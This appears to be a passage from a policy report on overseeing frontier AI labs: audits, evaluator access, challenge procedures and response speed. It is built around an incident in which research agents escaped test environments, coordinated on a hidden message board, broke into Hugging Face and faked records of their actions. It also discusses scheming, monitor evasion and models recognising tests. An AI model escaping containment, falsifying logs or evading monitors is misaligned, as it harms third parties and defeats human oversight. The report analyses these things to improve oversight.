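- At AAL-4, auditors can support it even if the lab is trying hard to deceive them. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and use hardware that reveals tampering with the logs.

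Even the strongest of these audits would confirm only the claim about size. A lab could use the missing 5 units to turn an existing model into a better hacker, so it also matters whether the lab chose the right claim to make.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier lab, and feasibility is the harder problem. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might not be until 2027, even if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing, but they also describe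 the weaknesses of the lower-level audits those organisations can currently offer.

### Why access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes a problem that occurs at every level. An evaluator can have extensive access and still be unable to support the conclusion the public most wants. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is a good example, partly because METR was open about its limits.

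Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both nonprofits, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. This was far more access than outsiders normally get after an incident.

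The lab often chooses the sample that an evaluator examines. For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that joined in without leaving those signs. METR raised the problem, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator that cannot choose its own sample can still run a check like this if it has a second set of records to compare against.

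Evaluators may also lack time or staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, was promised five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, NPR reports. It had to reduce the scope of its assessment. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit to OpenAI. It had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

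The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule that out. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because agents had faked some records of their own actions in about 7% of them. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

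METR could not test the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and its own researchers could not use it either. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data. The agreed scope was seven questions about events from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 onwards. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during that week in July, but not of whether OpenAI has since made a repeat unlikely.

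Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that more time and better samples would not solve. A clean result from queries alone may then reveal little about how the model acts in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes letting evaluators examine activations, which may show signs that a model has recognised a test even if it never says so. Apollo also argues that outsiders should get whatever access the lab's own testers used, unless the lab can show that outsiders do not need it. That is a sensible default, because otherwise outsiders may have to repeat the lab's tests with worse tools.

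### Laws that begin at release

The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A law that requires tests before release would not have applied to it.

Kwon and Casper examined how far American and European rules covered internal deployment as of January 2026. The widest gap was in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would ban the deployment of models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask, and they might not notice a company that never released its model.

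California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also tie their public reports on models to outside release, but both require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Both laws also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Regulators don't receive the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries.

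Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as probably covering most models that a company uses internally. But the company must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get the lab's general safety framework, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong. Labs do have some duties in California, New York and the EU, so the more serious gap there is in checking whether they meet them.

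Internal models can also change faster than the reports about them. Suppose a lab assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little every day and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the lab considered no single change large enough to report.

The focus on release is understandable because a release has a date, while an internal model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday use. A law that treated every experiment as deployment would burden ordinary research, including safety research. But regulation in some other industries starts before a product reaches the public. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans to regulators before they test a drug on people. An AI law could attach duties to an earlier event that is easy to date, such as the start of a training run above a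 certain size or the first time a lab lets a model change its code.

### The labs' case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, listed lost trade secrets, privacy breaches and weaker protection against misuse among the risks of outside access.

Testing can expose a lab's trade secrets even when the lab never hands over the model. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities used in grey-box testing can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several labs might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Firms discussing a merger often manage similar risks with a "clean team", whose members may see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the contents would create a conflict of interest. Labs could also have evaluators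 work through the labs' own servers, with temporary accounts and a log of every file they open.

METR itself provides some of the best evidence for the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have been after unreleased models probed its systems. Around the same time, a flaw in one of METR's public tools exposed a database that mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. METR believes nobody exploited the flaw. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public tools from its internal systems.

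These incidents are a strong reason not to send secrets to an evaluator's own computers, but a much weaker objection to inspection on the lab's premises, where the most sensitive material can stay in the building. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have also taken research secrets from at least two labs. The risk that matters is therefore the risk an evaluator adds, which is probably small when a few people read documents in a monitored room.

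Privacy is a separate concern because the information belongs to customers, who never agreed to let an evaluator read their conversations. Often the evaluator can instead test a safeguard with simulated traffic, or ask for records with the names removed. In harder cases, it can run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer where neither side sees the other's private data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An AI model could also summarise the sensitive records, although METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that evaluators should not rely too heavily on such summaries.

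Most of the labs' objections apply more strongly to publication than to inspection. An auditor can publish a redacted report and give the full version to the lab's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Some refusals will still be justified, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that if a company withholds access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. An independent body should settle any dispute.

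## Who must be able to challenge a decision, and how

An evaluator who finds a problem achieves little if the lab can ignore the finding. The ability to challenge decisions is meant to prevent that. Critics of labs need this ability, and so do the labs, because evaluators and regulators also make mistakes.

### Where the idea comes from

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* draws on two political theorists. Robert Dahl used contestability to measure how much opposition people in office face at elections. Philip Pettit extended the idea to the years between elections, arguing that citizens should be able to use institutions such as courts and ombudsmen to dispute decisions that do not serve the public interest. Officials who expect a challenge also have a reason to decide carefully in the first place.

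Administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions, turns this idea into procedure. The details vary between countries, but if an agency wants to revoke someone's licence, that person can generally expect to hear the grounds, respond to them, receive a reasoned decision and appeal to somebody who did not make it. These rights entitle the person to a real answer, but the agency may still revoke the licence.

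A company can consult the public without giving people any way to challenge its decisions. Anthropic once recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. These exercises can collect useful views, but the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt. A participant who thinks the company should not have trained the model at all has no way to pursue that objection.

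### Three directions of challenge

The governor has to be able to challenge the lab, or the lab's own account will stand. OpenAI supplied more transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in when METR objected to the first selection, but it could have refused. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between labs and evaluators, who work without uniform rules. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a lab's board, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding when their findings are unflattering. Without access to the board, an evaluator may have to complain to the manager who made the disputed decision.

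The lab has to be able to challenge the governor, or the governor's mistakes will go uncorrected. METR's misreading of the name "PHASEONE" was harmless, but a similar error in an order to halt a release could cost a lab a lot of money and would give every other lab a reason to share less.

Finally, members of the public and rival experts must be able to challenge both the lab and its evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access has a reason not to press too hard, and the lab has no reason to complain about that. Outsiders are freer to object. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the evaluator Apollo Research work inside the company. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*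 (2026). Governments can also challenge a lab in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same month, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* names three things that public challengers need: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. Independent information is probably the hardest to get from a frontier lab. Apollo published some of the terms of its access, which gave critics something specific to examine, but they could not see what OpenAI actually handed over.

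The same article accepts that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. A rival lab could use objections to delay a competitor, and a governor that had to answer every complaint would have little time for other work. One reasonable filter is to guarantee a reply only to challengers who bring evidence against a specific claim by the lab or governor.

### From a claim to a public record

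A lab that says only that it takes safety seriously is hard to refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore centers its proposed assessments on verifying or falsifying a lab's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues likewise define auditing partly as verifying such claims, and OpenAI considers evaluation reports most useful when they specify which claim a test was designed to examine.

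Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company focuses on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo holds that a lab must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue developing frontier AI safely:

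1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. Someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The third claim can show how a challenge might work. The steps and figures here are an invented illustration, not Apollo's procedure.

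Suppose a lab claims that its newest model never attempted subversion in two million sessions of internal use between March and August. The lab wrote down in advance what counts as an attempt. As evidence, it offers the records of an automatic monitor that flagged 400 sessions. Staff read all 400 and found no subversion.

The evaluator then tries to prove the lab wrong. It rereads the flagged sessions, but the greater danger is in the sessions that the monitor passed, so it also reads 3,000 of those, chosen at random, and finds no attempts. If one in 1,000 unflagged sessions contained an attempt, there would be about 2,000 attempts in total, and a sample of this size would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The evaluator also plants 200 fake attempts in the records, and the monitor catches 180 (90%).

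The lab replies in writing that 12 of the 20 missed attempts relied on a tool that the model could not use inside the company. The evaluator checks the model's permissions and agrees. Without those 12, the monitor caught 180 of 188, or about 96%. The lab's reply has corrected an error in the evaluator's test, but its original claim that there were no attempts is still too strong. The lab can say only that a monitor that catches about 96% of planted attempts found no real ones.

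Planted attempts may also be easier to catch than real ones. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that a test would expose a misaligned model. One is to check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, and the other is to check whether the test catches bad behaviour researchers have planted in similar models. It argues that neither method currently provides strong evidence. An outside expert who made that argument here would be challenging both the lab and the evaluator, who might otherwise have agreed on the 96% figure without looking further.

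All this matters only if a decision is still open. If the lab was still planning to let the model change company code without human approval, it could wait until the monitor catches the eight remaining kinds of attempt. If the model has had that permission since March, finding out that the monitor misses them comes too late to prevent what has already happened. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

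The last step is to publish a record of the original claim, the objection, the reply and the decision, leaving out details that would help a model evade the monitor. The record should keep the original wording so that the lab can't quietly replace "never" with "96%" and appear to have been right all along.

Apollo's actual agreement with OpenAI provides for some of this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it covers essentially the same four claims and promises two public reports. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

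In a public argument in early December 2026, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of withholding the access it had promised by treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

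Chen's complaint is understandable because public accusations can make a negotiation harder, but an evaluator with little other leverage may see no better option. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the two accounts. A shared log of requests, with the date and reason for each refusal, would have given them evidence to assess.

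### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees often learn of a problem before evaluators do, and can tell them which records to ask for. In October 2026 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help with the investigation. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal.

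OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

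The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. He noted that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared, which urged labs to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the press.

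Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A lab must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But those reasons don't explain why it would withhold the allegation from the people it accuses. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. If that is true, they had no proper way to contest the decision. An arbitrator bound to secrecy could have examined the evidence and heard their replies without exposing anything to competitors.

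The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to third parties, even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. Employees who cannot tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid them all.

Clear rules would help. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked for them in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic has a fairly clear rule that staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, including model architectures. An employee can follow that rule and later show that they did. But it excludes architecture, and the researchers at OpenAI were worried that new architectures would make models' reasoning harder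 to monitor. Someone with that concern needs another route, perhaps to a board member or a regulator cleared to see the design.

Evaluators also need rules for such conversations. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised OpenAI employees, and formal conversations must be documented. A record protects employees if the company later accuses them of saying too much, but it may also deter them from criticising a manager. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want evaluators to have candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Both could coexist if employees used documented conversations for routine questions and private ones for concerns about their superiors.

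### The lab's right to know the rules

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary, not a licensing requirement, and labs that took part would submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed a draft with companies on August 4 and had no plans to publish the framework. A White House official told Semafor that it was ready by the August 1 deadline, but people familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 meeting. Companies not invited to the meeting might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

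Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argued in June that the scheme was voluntary only in name. His Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views. Ball pointed out that the government had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request. He considered this licensing with unknown requirements. He wrote that even the officials did not seem to know what a lab would have to do to satisfy them, so they would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard.

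That prediction was too pessimistic. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and the government let Anthropic's models return after working with the company on security. But Ball's criticism of the unknown requirements still holds. When the criteria are secret, the next lab learns very little from an approval about what it must do. A lab that is refused cannot show that it met the standard, outside experts cannot show that the standard is too weak, and the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or its developer negotiated well.

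Officials may have good reasons for some secrecy. If they published their exact tests for hacking or biological weapons, labs could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn something useful. Learner drivers know what the examiner will assess but not the route. Similarly, the government could keep the test questions secret but publish the risks it tests for, the level of danger that would block a release, who decides and how to appeal.

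### What challenges cost in time

Replies and appeals take time that the lab and the public may not have. Ball notes that a lab recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. A slow procedure can also hurt the public if a lab uses appeals to keep a dangerous model running.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar trade-off in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments before a full hearing, partly because he could have one afterwards. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and how much that procedure would burden the government.

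The same reasoning gives a rough test for an AI governor. Let r be the amount by which a further round of challenge reduces the chance of a wrong decision, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of the delay. The extra round is worthwhile if

r × L > c

Suppose a two-week review costs $100 million in delay and reduces the chance of wrongly approving a release from 5% to 3%. The review is worthwhile if a wrong approval would cause more than $5 billion of harm, since 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. A minor update would rarely meet that test, but a model that might help someone make a pathogen could. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, and a governor would also have to count the benefits the public loses during the delay.

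The time that challenges take may justify limiting some of them, but it is a poor reason to abolish them. If the lab can release the model while a challenge is pending, it gains by prolonging the dispute. But if the model stays on hold until the challenge is resolved, the governor can in effect ban it by never replying. One remedy is a hold that expires by a set deadline unless the governor gives written reasons for extending it. In an emergency, the governor could order a stop first and hear the lab within days, because a lab can resume a paused training run but cannot recall published model weights.

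Evaluators can also dispute a lab's safety claims earlier if the lab states them when training begins. The lab can then respond during training without postponing anything, whereas the same objection raised the day before release could delay the release by a week.

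## How fast a governor must detect, decide and act

A governor can see a danger, hear every objection and still fail because it acts too late. Its response time has four parts:

1. Time to detect: from the start of the dangerous activity until somebody notices a sign of it.
2. Time to establish what happened: until somebody understands the sign well enough to choose a response.
3. Time to decide: until a person with authority gives an order, or chooses not to.
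4. Time to act: until the order takes effect.

The governor is fast enough only if

detect + establish + decide + act < time until the harm is done or nobody can undo it

Suppose an AI agent that escapes a test environment needs 72 hours to do serious damage. If staff take 24 hours to notice, 30 to work out what happened, 12 to decide and 2 to shut the agent down, they finish after 68 hours, just in time. If the only person who can authorise a shutdown is away for a day, the decision takes 36 hours and the total rises to 92. A faster off switch would save at most 2 of those hours, which is too little to prevent the damage.

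Several bodies may share the work of detecting, deciding and acting, and each handover adds time. A lab may notice a warning sign, an evaluator may interpret it, and a regulator may be the only one able to order a stop. Nobody knows in advance how much time they will have.

### Why late information weakens control

A feedback loop observes a system, compares it with what somebody wants and corrects the difference. If the observations arrive late, the correction can be wrong. When a shower takes 20 seconds to respond to the tap, an impatient person keeps turning it towards hot, gets scalded, then turns it too far back. A governor with old information may similarly miss a new danger or keep restricting a lab over a flaw the lab has already fixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that overseers may keep their formal authority but lose practical control when a system changes faster than they can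 respond.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of AI capability. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a governor whose information is three months old is acting on a score that is about 3.5 points too low. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored about 4.4 points higher than o1, released four months earlier.

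The uncertainty about a single model's score on the index can exceed 3.5 points. Measurement errors can go either way, but a time lag always makes the frontier look less capable than it is, and the lag matters more if progress speeds up. The policy writer Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. If the whole frontier sped up as much, a three-month lag would amount to 7 points.

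### What took so long in the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the four parts because OpenAI published a detailed timeline in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first request on an improvised message board. |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this activity. |
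| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that somebody has gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, using a rebuilt service. |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and create a new message board. |
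| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the evaluations at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the family of research models involved, then finds and stops one remaining version. |

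A different part of the response failed at each stage. In late May somebody noticed the behaviour quickly, but OpenAI did not work out what it meant. The leaders who handled the July 5 response still did not know that the message board existed.

In late June, the response failed at the decision stage. The alert came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access, and responders found the right evaluation, but staff let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this choice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

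In early July, OpenAI staff blocked the known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and restarted the evaluations two days after opening the incident. These measures were not thorough enough, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

After that, OpenAI failed to detect the agents' activity in time. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8 and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11. OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent this, but the alert that led it to stop the evaluations came after eleven and a half days. Its staff then took about five and a half hours to begin shutting the evaluations down. That would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face if the alert had come in the first two days, but it was too slow to protect OpenAI itself, because agents read 956 stored secrets in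 its cloud systems during those hours.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. A day should be enough if staff stop the evaluation, though the June alert shows that they might not. The estimate may also be somewhat generous, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely.

Outsiders had even less chance of intervening. Of these, the victim, Hugging Face, did best. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But Hugging Face could see only its own systems. METR's investigators did not start work at OpenAI until July 29. That same day, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted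 how much the two companies had disclosed. OpenAI published its full report on August 26, 36 days after it first admitted its involvement.

Detection can be slow. Anthropic discovered by reviewing its records that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

### Thirty days beside the release calendar

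The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary federal review of new models, which allows up to 30 days before a lab releases a model to other trusted partners.

A 30-day review fits between some releases. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9 and still described its next model, Astra, as upcoming on August 26, so at least 48 days separated them. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, so it would rise by only a little over one point during a review. Reviews could still overlap. If five labs each released a model every 50 days, the government would receive a new one every ten days on average and have three under review at any time. A lab that released a model every two weeks would usually have two under review by itself.

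A release can wait 30 days, but activity inside the lab continues in the meantime. The agents copied Hugging Face's private code less than six days after regaining internet access.

A maximum of 30 days also means little if nobody knows when the count starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observes that the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 left undefined when the count starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. The finished framework may answer these questions, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

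De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes that the lab be free to release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. An understaffed governor would then approve models by default. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, so that deadlines put pressure on the regulator while protecting the public. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the burial of certain untreated wastes unless regulators set treatment standards in time. This gave companies that wanted to keep burying waste a reason to want the standards finished. A default against release seems safer for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but De Mooy's default is more reasonable for a routine update.

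### Two clocks: time to build and time to check

Labs could also let outsiders see whether checking is keeping up with development. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two numbers for each new model generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were set in advance. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

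Comparing how long checking and building take is meant to warn of "review debt", which builds up when a lab trains or deploys a new model before anyone has adequately assessed important problems found in the last one. Checking need not take less time than building, and no particular ratio marks a loss of control.

Suppose a lab finishes a model every 75 days and its only review team needs 90 days for each. The team starts on the second model 15 days late and on the fifth 60 days late, when the lab has almost finished the sixth. A second team would prevent this backlog, but it would not help if the lab needs the findings on one model before it can safely train the next.

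To prevent this, the lab would publish a rule stating which tests it must complete and which incidents it must review before it takes the next major step. A lab could publish the clocks and the rule without waiting for its rivals. Making the rule binding would put the lab at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same, so Rosenbacke and colleagues leave that to a later contract.

A lab can easily manipulate either clock. It can start the building clock late by calling the first months of training an experiment, which is easier now that several models may be developed from the same base model. The proposed remedy is to record each stage separately, starting with the first training run. A lab can also shorten the checking clock by narrowing the review or declaring it complete while the reviewers still don't understand the model. An independent body should define in advance what counts as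 a complete review, much as medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial begins. The supervisor, not the lab, should keep the original logs and publish any change to the rules for measuring either period.

The length of a review is also hard to interpret. A review might take 90 days because the model is hard to understand or because the lab spent 60 of them finding documents. Reviewers could record separately how long they worked and how long they waited for the lab. Even accurate records would not show that a model is safe, because the time spent on a review does not determine its quality.

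### Stops agreed in advance

A governor can shorten the time to decide by making the decision beforehand. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether it is bad enough to justify a halt. In the United States, a drop of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A drop of 20% ends trading until the next day. After a short halt, the exchanges collect orders and restart with an auction.

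A similar rule for a lab would need the same elements:

- Trigger: an agent reaches the internet from a test environment that the lab meant to seal off.
- Duration: the lab pauses all runs in that environment for at least 24 hours.
- Restart: somebody outside the team confirms that staff know how the agent got out, have closed the route and have searched other runs for the same behaviour.

The condition for restarting deserves as much care as the trigger for pausing. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July, but restarted them while the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. If they had been required to search other runs before restarting, they might have found it.

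OpenAI has since adopted its own trigger. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff should have paused the evaluation on June 27 if they had classed the alert as severe enough, because the alert was real. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But OpenAI didn't link that alert to a particular evaluation until later, and staff can't easily pause an activity they haven't identified. They would need permission to pause every activity that might have caused the alert.

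Unlike the level of a share index, which anyone can see, the severity of an alert about an AI agent is a matter of judgment. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, rules move discretion into defining and verifying the trigger rather than eliminating it. A lab that wanted to avoid pauses could classify fewer alerts as severe.

An outside governor can realistically approve the triggers for a pause in advance, plant fake incidents to see whether staff respond, inspect the record of every alert that did not lead to a pause, and test the off switch. It probably can't respond to each emergency within hours, particularly if it first has to hear about the emergency from the lab. Kornbluh describes an expert report for California's governor that would require labs to prove that their shutdown controls work. Who may lawfully order a stop also needs to be settled before an emergency.

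### The case against speed

Fast systems produce false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. Staff would receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm stopped work, researchers would soon look for ways around the monitor. Staff who had to review every alarm in a hurry might dismiss the real one.

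Automatic blocks can also obstruct the people responding to an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to use an openly available model on its own computers. It advised other companies to have such a model ready in advance, though it did not conclude that the safeguards were a mistake.

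Governments can also act fast, and with less explanation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order did not include specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

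The added safeguards suggest the concern may have had some basis, so the order was not necessarily rash just because it was sudden. But universities, hospitals and banks that relied on the models had no warning, and Anthropic could not properly dispute the concern because the letter did not explain it.

Stops agreed in advance can backfire. China introduced stock-market circuit breakers in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two days in the first week, and regulators then suspended the breakers. One common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. A lab that expected a stop at a particular capability level might similarly rush to release a model before anyone measured its capabilities.

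The evidence a governor should require depends on the cost of the stop. If pausing an evaluation costs $200,000 and could prevent $20 million of damage, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. If withdrawing a public model costs $200 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, the chance would have to exceed 20%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the comparison supports a low threshold for short pauses of internal work and a higher one for switching off a product that millions of people use.

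### Which decisions can wait for review

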